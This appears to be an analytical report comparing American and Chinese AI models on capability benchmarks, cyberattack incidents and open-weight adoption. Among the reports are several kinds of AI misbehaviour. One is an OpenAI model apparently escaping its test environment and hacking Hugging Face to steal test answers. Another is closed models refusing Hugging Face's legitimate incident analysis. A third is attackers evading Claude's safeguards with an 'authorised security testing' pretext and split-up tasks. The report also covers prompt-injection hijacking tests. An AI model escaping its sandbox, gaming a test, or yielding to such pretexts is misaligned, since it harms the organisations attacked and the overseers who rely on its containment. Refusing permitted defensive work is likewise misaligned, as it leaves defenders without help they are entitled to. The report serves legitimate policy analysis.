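On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. It found GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI's separate tasks gave the same result for hacking. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

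| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing attacks on browser software) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
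| OTIS AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The Chinese models almost match the American ones in mathematics and science, where every model scores so close to the maximum that the tests can no longer separate them. They are far behind in writing attacks and on PortBench. An overall percentage gap is therefore hard to interpret, because it depends heavily on which tests are included. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the two countries' top models at around 3%, the lowest on record. GLM-5.2 is 4% below GPT-5.5 on the science test and 47% below it on PortBench.

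In the joint evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly more than in CAISI's own report. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The benchmark has 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, an attack that lets the intruder run any code, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

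#### Resistance to malicious instructions

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 for two weaknesses. The first is hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document so that a model working for somebody else carries them out. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When a program kept searching for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models.

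The second is how often the models help with harmful requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused when CAISI gave it the practical work of writing an attack. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI did not modify the weights to remove refusals before testing, so these results show only how much help people can get by asking.

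The GLM-5.2 assessment did not test for political censorship, and the Kimi K3 evaluation covered only hacking, so neither shows whether newer Chinese models are less censored than the ones NIST criticised in 2025.

#### Objections to the method

CAISI does not average its test results. It assumes that each model has a single level of ability θ and each task a level of difficulty δ, and that the chance of success depends on the difference:

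p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the values that best fit all the results and rescales them so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, according to the Russian site takoekino.pro's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026). That 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 would solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. But a single score is a crude description of a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking, and it depends on how many tests of each kind CAISI includes.

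Critics of the V4 Pro evaluation complained that two of its nine benchmarks were not public and that the gap was widest on those two. The first objection is fair because outsiders cannot repeat such tests, although secrecy also prevents developers from training on the questions. The second is weaker. The article's example of a closed benchmark is CTF-Archive, a set of hacking puzzles that CAISI's later report describes as public. The gap is also among the widest on ExploitBench, which is public.

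Critics also called the cost comparison convenient for American companies. CAISI left out American models that performed much worse than V4 Pro or cost much more, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. But V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, so the comparison still mostly favored the Chinese model.

The most important disagreement is about whether the gap is widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that CAISI's May evaluation showed a widening gap, while Artificial Analysis's index showed a fairly constant one. It also said that CAISI probably had a political agenda. Two months later, CAISI estimated the gap at six months, down from eight. That does not fit a steadily widening gap, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

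The government has a stake in the result. When NIST published the first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates". However, CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese models, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, and it checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's own results. AISI, which belongs to another government, reached similar conclusions about hacking. American politicians can also make use of a small gap. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that near-frontier performance was helping Chinese models spread through the American economy, and attributed much of that performance to copying from American models.

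### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for flaws before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. A four-month lag is too short for some repairs, such as the Linux fixes that took a median of about six months to reach Google's Pixel phones. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, said that a hospital cannot adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

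To prepare, defenders also need access to the closed model during those months. If its developer restricts it to a few large customers, the volunteers who maintain small software projects may have to wait for a comparable open-weight model, which attackers would get at the same time.

This complicates Zuckerberg's argument that defenders win because they run similar models on more machines. In 2026 the best-placed defenders also had better models, because some developers had not published theirs. The ExploitBench results show that a model half a year ahead can do things the trailing models can't. If all the leading models were open, large defenders would lose their lead in model quality and have to rely on compute alone.

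The lag also bears on his claim that closing American models will not work. Chinese developers took months to match the leading closed models, so those models kept a lead over what was publicly available. This suggests that publishing them would have given up an advantage, unless China had already stolen them. The measurements are weak evidence about theft, because a government that had stolen a model would probably use it in secret. They also do not prove that keeping the models closed caused the lead, since American companies may also have had more chips or better methods.

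An American company that stopped improving its models could expect an open-weight model to match them in about six months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A nine-month lag would give defenders more time, but it would still not keep a capability from China for long.

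## Attacks and defences that used open models

AISI and CAISI measured hacking ability on simulated networks. Reports of real incidents can show who uses open-weight models, and whether well-equipped defenders keep attackers in check when both sides have similar models. In the second half of 2026, an American company that had been hacked and an espionage group linked to China both used Chinese open-weight models.

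### Hugging Face's response to a break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they reached some internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that its services use. The company found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models it hosts. It did not yet know whose agents they were.

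Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attack on Hugging Face had come from its own models. Several were involved, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with the safeguards off. According to Willison's summary, the unreleased model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

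Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, had flagged the intrusion. Staff then had to reconstruct what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried closed models through paid services, but the work required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune.

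Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. Analysis agents using the model reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company said this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the log, which referred to live credentials, inside the company.

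Fortune initially reported that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, both to detect the attack and to analyse it afterwards, but the company credits the model only with the analysis.

### Why Zuckerberg cites the case

In his August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg wrote that companies like Hugging Face had used open models "to patch vulnerabilities". This is inaccurate, since Hugging Face says it used GLM-5.2 to study the attack and does not say the model helped close the flaws. The incident still supports his argument that defenders benefit from models they can run without anyone's permission. Willison called it the strongest case yet that uneven access to models makes software harder to secure.

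David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, drew a similar conclusion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He saw no reason to limit American models "on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". He also claimed that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. If he is right, that example fits Zuckerberg's point about patching better than the Hugging Face example does.

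The case also bears on Zuckerberg's claim about China. Sherman (2026) pointed out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American model had attacked an American company and a Chinese model had helped with the defence. Hugging Face still had access to a capable model, but restrictions on American models led it to use a Chinese one.

However, the case does not show that Hugging Face needed published weights. The company wrote that its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. A closed developer could loosen those safeguards for defenders it had vetted, and Anthropic already gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work, as Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg. A company would have to arrange such access before an attack, but following Hugging Face's advice to have an open model vetted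 and ready also takes preparation.

Trusted access would have solved the problem of refusals but not of confidentiality. Hugging Face did not know at first who was behind the attack. If it had used OpenAI's service for the analysis, it would have sent its log to the company whose agents had broken in.

Running an open model can require expensive servers. In the comments on Hugging Face's post, one reader asked whether a small version of Qwen would be enough for organisations without them. Another replied that GLM-5.2 could run on four small machines, but neither reader had tested these setups on a comparable attack.

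The case is a poor test of Zuckerberg's claim that defenders with more compute can hold attackers in check, because OpenAI almost certainly had more compute than Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents also used at least one model more capable than any available to the public. GLM-5.2 still helped Hugging Face understand the attack quickly, but it didn't stop the agents from getting in. The incident also shows that a developer can keep a model's weights private and still fail to contain its attacks.

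### The campaign in 14 countries

On 29 October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike reported that a group it calls Vapor Panda and links to China had used a DeepSeek model to help carry out cyberattacks. According to *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), the group also used a second commercial language model and ARTEX, a program that lets language models run hacking tools as a team of agents. The campaign began on 17 October and targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence and semiconductor firms.

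The evidence about the model's role is unusually direct, because the server that controlled the agents sometimes exposed its files to the internet and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), the transcripts contained orders in Chinese, labelled "human instruction" and stamped with Chinese time. The link to a particular group is less certain, because it is CrowdStrike's judgement and no government or victim had publicly confirmed it when the report appeared.

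It is also unclear how many of the attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had installed a backdoor and carried out further activity at nine organisations. But it told Kapko (2026, *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*) with moderate confidence that about 70% of the targets, or roughly 140, were confirmed or probable compromises. Nine is probably too low as an estimate of all successful break-ins, while 140 may include false alarms.

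Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) explained that a person chose the targets, set the goals and stepped in at decision points, while the model selected which commands to run. When one approach failed, the agents tried another. The operator sometimes supplied essential material, such as the 2022 data given to the agents for an attack on a Greek government body. The data contained security keys that the organisation had probably never changed, and the agents used them to read officials' email.

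The main difference from earlier campaigns was speed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that human attackers typically entered up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. At those rates, a person working eight hours a day would enter about 3,500 commands in 11 days, while agents running around the clock would enter 396,000, more than 100 times as many. The difference in useful work was surely smaller, because the agents may not have kept up that pace and some of their commands led nowhere.

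### What the attackers could have done without DeepSeek

Vapor Panda had been active since 2021, but CrowdStrike had not seen it use AI before. Meyers said only the speed and scale of these attacks were new. Without any model, the group could probably still have broken into some of the same organisations, especially where it already held old keys, but it could hardly have pursued more than 200 targets in 11 days without many more people. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's conclusion that the agents probably let one operator try more techniques on more targets at once than they could manually.

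Other research suggests that models mostly increase the scale of attacks. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. Some of that increase may have had other causes, such as new orders from the government. In July, Unit 42, a team of security researchers, described a separate campaign in which a Chinese-speaking attacker had DeepSeek look for targets and start attacks without human help. The confirmed damage, however, came from what the attacker did by hand.

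Comparing DeepSeek with closed models is a more relevant test of Zuckerberg's argument. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it also works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, and another attacker had already used ARTEX alongside Claude agents against South Korean banks. Charles Li of TeamT5 said that Chinese hackers prized Western models but needed much more effort to get past their safeguards, whereas DeepSeek was fairly powerful and had very weak safeguards. So DeepSeek probably saved Vapor Panda some effort but didn't give it an ability it couldn't have obtained elsewhere.

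It may also have saved money. In one intrusion, the planning agents processed about 1.4 billion input tokens. These would cost $5,600 at the $4 per million that Meta charges for Muse Wonder, and $560 at a tenth of that price. A state can easily pay either amount, but for a criminal who tries hundreds of targets and expects most attempts to fail, the difference could decide whether the attacks are worth making.

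Most accounts of the campaign don't say whether the group ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines or paid to use the model online. CrowdStrike's phrase "another commercial LLM" fits paid online use at least as well as self-hosting. If the group used DeepSeek's own service, the company could have seen the requests and closed the accounts, and the case would be stronger evidence about one developer's weak safeguards than about published weights. The group could still have switched to running the published weights itself if DeepSeek had cut it off.

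ARTEX contains no model, but its code has been as hard to recall as published model weights. Its author published the code on GitHub in July 2026 and withdrew it around 8 October because of the attacks. Vapor Panda began its campaign nine days later. In November, the FBI warned that attackers were still using modified copies and a paid edition, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026).

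### Espionage through a closed model

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude, its closed model, in a large espionage campaign. The company attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, TheBlaze reported. The attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company, and broke the attacks into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign, according to Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude*.

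The division of labour was much like Vapor Panda's, but the attackers had to send their requests through Anthropic's servers. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, according to a company statement reposted by VUB, a university in Brussels. It could then study the requests and close the accounts, which no developer could have done if the attackers had run an open-weight model themselves.

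This advantage is real but limited. Anthropic detected the campaign only after it had begun, and the attackers could open new accounts or switch to another model. CrowdStrike found four other groups that had carried out attacks between May and August 2026, mostly with Claude and partly with DeepSeek's open-weight models. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) reports that the groups often got past the safeguards with the same pretext, describing the work as authorised security testing. One group compromised at least 15 organisations while targeting health care in Argentina.

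Safeguards that stopped Hugging Face's investigators failed to stop several groups of criminals. The investigators needed to submit real attack data quickly, while the attackers had time to invent a cover story and split up their requests. The safeguards may also have deterred many less persistent people, and nobody would have reported those failed attempts, so these cases cannot show that the safeguards do more harm than good.

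In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and spyware companies. Only one case, which concerned illicit distillation, involved its more capable Fable or Mythos-class models. This is consistent with tighter restrictions keeping attackers away from the best models, but Anthropic may also have missed some cases. It selected cases that were notable or new, so the report does not show how common each kind of misuse is.

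### Whether more compute helped the defenders

Zuckerberg's argument about compute holds only if defenders use their advantage before attackers arrive. In the Greek case, defenders could have blocked that line of attack by changing the old keys, which requires no AI. A larger organisation could use a model to search its systems for such oversights, but somebody would still have to fix them.

CrowdStrike's report contains some evidence in his favour. The operators told their agents to look for Windows machines without the company's protective software. If attackers avoid well-defended machines, a large defender can protect its customers even against a fast-moving group. But CrowdStrike sells that software, so it had a reason to mention this detail, and attackers who avoid protected machines may move on to someone else. The campaign included extensive break-ins at the foreign ministries of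 two Latin American countries and a probable break-in at that of a third. This gives some support to Chaudhry's warning that AI-assisted attacks would be especially dangerous for countries with few resources, but CrowdStrike has not published enough about the victims to compare success rates in rich and poor countries.

The campaign also differs from the case of large institutions facing small bad actors. If CrowdStrike is right about Vapor Panda, a powerful state backed the attackers, and many of their targets had fewer resources. If both sides used similar models, the attackers would then have more compute.

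In the August essay, Zuckerberg added that defenders would "in some cases" have more advanced models as well as more compute. The advantage in models lasts only while somebody withholds them from attackers. He proposed that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it could repair critical systems before release. Z.ai tried something similar with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. According to Ding and Anderson, it carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to flaws before publishing the model in August. A developer can therefore give defenders a head start and still publish the weights.

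### Which cases become public

Researchers learned about most of these attacks because the attackers were careless. All four groups that used Claude and DeepSeek had left their servers open to anyone on the internet. Cisco's Talos group studied chat logs that hackers had accidentally exposed and found that the hackers mostly used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). But the logs included records from tools made by closed-model developers, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, so the finding may partly reflect which programs keep such records. ThreatDown, a security company, found that many criminal AI services resell access to ordinary commercial models, including ones from Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

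Attackers who run a model on their own machines leave no provider's log, and investigators who see only the victim's side of an attack often cannot tell which model was involved. TeamT5 said it could not always identify the model. Counting known cases can therefore give the wrong answer about whether attackers use open or closed models more. Suppose developers of closed models detect half of the attacks made through their services, while researchers discover one in 20 of those made with locally run open models. If the public record showed 50 attacks with closed models and ten with open ones, the true numbers would be 100 and 200.

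Closed developers also decide what to report about themselves, and may want to hide embarrassing misuse or publicise a dramatic case to show how capable their models are and how well they monitor them. Security companies have a commercial interest in alarming reports. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October with one day of the month left, but some of the increase may be due to better detection.

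Defensive successes are probably even harder to count. A hospital that uses an open-weight model to find and fix a flaw has no incident to report, and nobody can say whether an attacker would have found it. The known cases may therefore understate how much open models help both defenders and attackers.

No open-weight model is known to have caused a catastrophe, but it is too early for that to be very reassuring. TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3 by August 2026, but Moonshot had only just published the weights, and TeamT5 thought the model was too expensive for hackers to run. Even if Kimi K3 created a 20% chance of a catastrophe each year, the chance of seeing none in the first four months would be 93%.

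## Which open models people use, and how that is measured

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Llama could become the industry standard if it stayed competitive, efficient and open. He also expected an open ecosystem to keep the United States in the lead. Counts of downloads, derivatives and processed text give some idea of which models most people use, which reports of attacks cannot show. On these measures, Llama has lost its lead, mostly to Alibaba's Qwen, and Chinese open-weight models have overtaken American ones. Whether this supports Zuckerberg's warning about closing American models depends on why users switched.

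### How Qwen overtook Llama

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, followed about 1,500 language models published since the launch of ChatGPT. Hugging Face gave them monthly download figures up to July 2025, and after that they recorded the totals themselves daily. They left out image generators and embedding models (which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search). They were selective because small, specialised models can dominate download figures while having little effect on the technology.

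European models led at first, thanks to Mistral. American models took the lead after Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and Chinese models passed them in late July 2025. Qwen passed Llama in September 2025, with 325.4 million downloads to Llama's 323.7 million. By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million and Llama had 476.0 million.

These totals go back to November 2023, so they are slow to reflect developers switching models. Between September and March, Qwen gained 616.7 million downloads, about four times Llama's 152.3 million. Llama still had about 25 million downloads a month, but people seem to have wanted its older versions. In May 2026, a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters was the most downloaded model in its size class, while no Llama 4 model was in the top ten of any class.

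Developers who modify models began to switch earlier. Llama was the base for 44% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in August 2024. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 the next month, and Qwen began to take share from Llama. In February 2026, Qwen was the base for 69% of new derivatives and Llama for 11%.

Lambert and Brand also used data from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests on to many models. Llama's share of the tokens that open models processed there fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. OpenRouter supplied figures only for the ten most used open models each month, so zero means no Llama model made the list, though some people may still have used one. Over 14 months, Chinese models' share rose from 2.8% to 72.7%.

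### Why the totals differ so much

Hugging Face published its own count in August 2026. Qwen had about 2.045 billion downloads on the site so far that year, Google's models had 418 million and Meta's had 227 million, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily article that the Chinese trade body CCPIT republished. Qwen's 2026 figure is more than twice the total that Lambert and Brand had found for all years up to March.

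Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted downloads differently, including only those within a year of a model's release. They found over 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025, more than Lambert and Brand counted for all Llama versions over their entire period.

| Count | Period | Qwen (millions) | Llama or Meta (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | 942.1 | 476.0 | 2.0 |
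| Lambert and Brand | September 2025 to March 2026 | 616.7 | 152.3 | 4.0 |
| Praas and colleagues (Qwen2.5; Llama 3.1 and 3.2) | 2025 | over 750 | over 500 | about 1.5 |
| Hugging Face (all of Meta's models) | 2026 to mid-August | 2,045 | 227 | 9.0 |

Growth explains part of the difference. In Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026. At that rate, it would have reached about 1.15 billion between January and mid-August, so faster growth or a broader count must account for the other 900 million.

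Hugging Face probably counted many models that Lambert and Brand left out. theCUBE Research noted that, among models on the site that state their size, those with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads. In Lambert and Brand's selection, models with seven to nine billion parameters are the largest class, with a third of downloads.

Alibaba's own figure of more than 3 billion downloads also includes other platforms, such as China's ModelScope. CCPIT describes it as a cumulative total, but Rai (2026) wrote in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Qwen had gained all 3 billion in six months. Qwen is ahead by every count, but the size of its lead depends on which models and what period are counted.

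### What downloads, derivatives and tokens miss

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a person or a program requests a model's files. A company whose automated tests fetch a small model 100 times a day would add 36,500 downloads in a year, while a company that fetched a large model once and served millions of customers from its own copy would add only one. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reported that coding agents now also fetch models directly, so a smaller share of downloads reflects a person's decision.

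This favours developers of small models. Qwen accounts for 44% of downloads of models with fewer than ten billion parameters, according to Lambert and Brand, but DeepSeek accounts for 47% of downloads of models with more than 250 billion. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Qwen's lead in downloads therefore probably exaggerates its lead in demanding work.

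Download counts can also credit the wrong developer. Hugging Face (2026) reported that independent developers, many of whom compress or adapt other people's models, accounted for 39% of downloads on its site in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. The country totals have a similar problem. Lambert and Brand assign each model to the country where its publisher has its headquarters, so DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B counts as Chinese even though DeepSeek built it on Llama.

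Derivatives are better evidence that somebody chose a model and worked on it. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face as counting 151,448 derivatives of Qwen in August 2026, 4.7 times as many as for Llama. But the count depends on people naming the model they started from, and it includes work of very different value. Lambert and Brand excluded compressed copies for home computers and anything with five or fewer downloads, but spam still distorted Qwen's figure for June 2024. Such counts also omit derivatives that companies keep private.

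Token share is the closest of the three measures to actual use, but OpenRouter's customers are not typical. They are mostly developers who want to switch easily between models, often to save money. The data leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and companies that run Qwen on their own servers.

The shares can also change quickly. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash had no share in December 2025 and 27.2% of open-model tokens in January 2026. Later in the year, one DeepSeek model processed 100 trillion tokens in a week, more than the next nine models together, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*. More than 40 providers offered that model through OpenRouter, so using a Chinese model does not necessarily send data to China or earn the model's developer any money.

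Figures for all models, open and closed, can be less decisive than they look. *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that OpenRouter handled 127 trillion tokens from 7 to 13 September 2026, with Chinese models processing 61.2 trillion and American models 21.8 trillion. It doesn't give a country for the other 44 trillion. American models would have been slightly ahead if they had processed all of these, although that is unlikely. By early December the Chinese lead was clear, at 73% to 19% on a tracker cited in *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (UA.News, 2026).

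Models with a clear lead in tokens can still earn a small share of the money. If American tokens cost ten times as much as Chinese ones on average, Chinese models would earn 28% of what customers spent on the two countries' models, despite having 73% of the tokens. If American tokens cost 30 times as much, the Chinese share of spending would be 11%. Token volume and spending can also grow at very different rates. According to OpenRouter's own figures, its volume of paid tokens grew 44-fold between January and November 2026, but spending grew only 7.6-fold because the average price fell by 83%.

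Consumers mostly use American models. UA.News also cited an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, which found that American models received over 90% of the traffic to American and Chinese AI websites in August 2025 and 81% of app downloads in the third quarter of 2026. China therefore leads among developers choosing models to build on, where Zuckerberg had expected Llama to win.

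### American companies that use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published "Beijing's AI Playbook" after a seven-month investigation. The committees' Republican chairmen concluded that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to trace.

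The committees' best-known figure comes from OpenRouter. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens in American customers' requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese (Uren, 2026). The committees warned that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because companies can run them privately. The data do miss private use, but they also leave out customers who buy directly from closed developers, so the share for the whole American market could be higher or lower than 60%.

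The committees also asked three companies for documents and briefings, which give a better picture of what the models do:

- Airbnb runs modified versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).
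- DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each for computing and serving. Replacing one of these, which is part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but the company could stop using most of the others almost immediately.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding program Cursor, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public found out only when an independent developer identified the original model, as Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reported.

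These companies adapt open-weight models to their own work, much as Zuckerberg said people would. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered only "limited flexibility". Airbnb and DoorDash also said they had not paid any Chinese developer, so records of payments to China would not have revealed this use.

The committees described the three companies as illustrative, so these cases can't show how common the practice is. DoorDash's threshold is also low. Twenty-five families at $5,000 each come to $125,000, a small sum for a large company, though the actual total may be much higher.

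In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reports that Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, expected companies to ignore security to save money at the outset. Uren found the companies' answers more reassuring. DoorDash, for example, treats everything a model produces as untrusted and checks that nobody has altered the model's files.

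#### The price comparison

The committees called cost a "major part" of the appeal of Chinese models. According to Uren, they found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token when customers buy access online. The difference in cost per finished task may not be the same, because models can use different numbers of tokens for the same task.

Suppose an American model costs $30 per million tokens, uses a million tokens on a task and succeeds 95% of the time. Its average cost per success is about $31.60. Suppose a Chinese model costs $1 per million tokens, but uses three million on the same task and succeeds 80% of the time. Its average cost per success is $3.75. The American model is then 30 times as expensive per token but only about eight times as expensive per success.

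Some companies, such as Airbnb, run models privately, and the committees did not compare the cost of doing so. The weights are free, but a server that costs $20 an hour costs about $175,000 a year, whether it is busy or idle. If it processes 100 billion tokens a year, each million costs $1.75, which is more than the $0.65 that DonanımHaber gives for a million output tokens from DeepSeek's popular model. If it processes only one billion, each million costs $175. A company with little work for the server would save money with an online service, but may still run its own model for privacy or control.

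### What caused the overtaking

Qwen passed Llama in September 2025, when Meta's newest models, the Llama 4 family, were still open-weight. Meta launched the closed Muse Spark seven months later, so its move to closed models cannot have caused Qwen to pass Llama. The committees' data therefore cannot show that closing American models handicapped the United States. A lack of new Llama models may have widened the gap afterwards, but even if Llama had gained twice as many downloads as it did between September and March, Qwen would still have led by more than 300 million in March.

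#### Quality and the number of models

Llama 4 disappointed users. Lambert and Brand say that after its release, adoption of Meta's models collapsed on services such as OpenRouter and stopped growing by other measures. Llama 4 also scored below DeepSeek's older R1 on Epoch AI's index.

However, Meta had lost its lead in quality before Llama 4, which failed to win it back. One of Lambert and Brand's measures comes from Arena, a site where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The best Chinese open-weight model passed the best American one there in December 2024, four months before Meta released Llama 4. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 then took up to 75.6% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter by June 2025. Lambert and Brand point out that a small advantage in quality can produce a much larger one in use, because people who can choose freely among open models tend to pick the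 best.

Quality explains DeepSeek's success better than Qwen's, which also owes a lot to the number of models Alibaba publishes. The Qwen3 family alone has 66 models, and Alibaba had released more than 460 Qwen models by August 2026. Developers can find a Qwen model that suits a phone, a laptop or a large server, and keep the same tools when they move to another size. Llama 3 had benefited from a range of sizes in the same way. Meta released few models in the year to March 2026, while Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, an update that summer and Qwen3.5 in February 2026.

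#### Licences and price

Chinese developers generally attach fewer conditions to their models than Meta did to Llama. Hugging Face examined 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters and found that 59% used Apache 2.0 and 22% used MIT, both standard open-source licences. None banned commercial use.

This probably helped, but Llama had become the most popular open model despite the conditions in its licence. Lambert and Brand count Llama 3's "permissive license" among the reasons for its success. The limit of 700 million users affected almost nobody. The conditions would have mattered more once developers could get an equally good model without them.

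Price cannot explain much of Qwen's lead in downloads, since Llama was free to download too. It matters more on services like OpenRouter, where customers pay for every token. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* stresses that Chinese developers focused on models that need less computing power and that users can deploy in many ways. The House committees emphasise state investment and subsidised computing more, which they say let the leading developers sustain heavy losses. Both explanations could be true, but if subsidies matter most, the low prices may not last. The Stanford researchers also considered the developers' long-term commercial prospects uncertain.

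#### American rivals that stayed closed

Other American companies' decisions support Zuckerberg's view better than Meta's do. While Llama was losing ground, OpenAI and Anthropic kept their best models closed, so no other American open-weight model was good enough to replace Llama.

OpenAI's later experience suggests that developers had not turned against American models and that a new American open model could have done well. OpenAI published gpt-oss just after Chinese models had taken the lead. Lambert and Brand compared each new model with the one that ranked tenth in downloads in the same size class at the same age. After 180 days, the larger gpt-oss model had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model. By May 2026 it had 37.8 million, six times as many as the next model in its class. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 11 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model in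 its class after 60 days.

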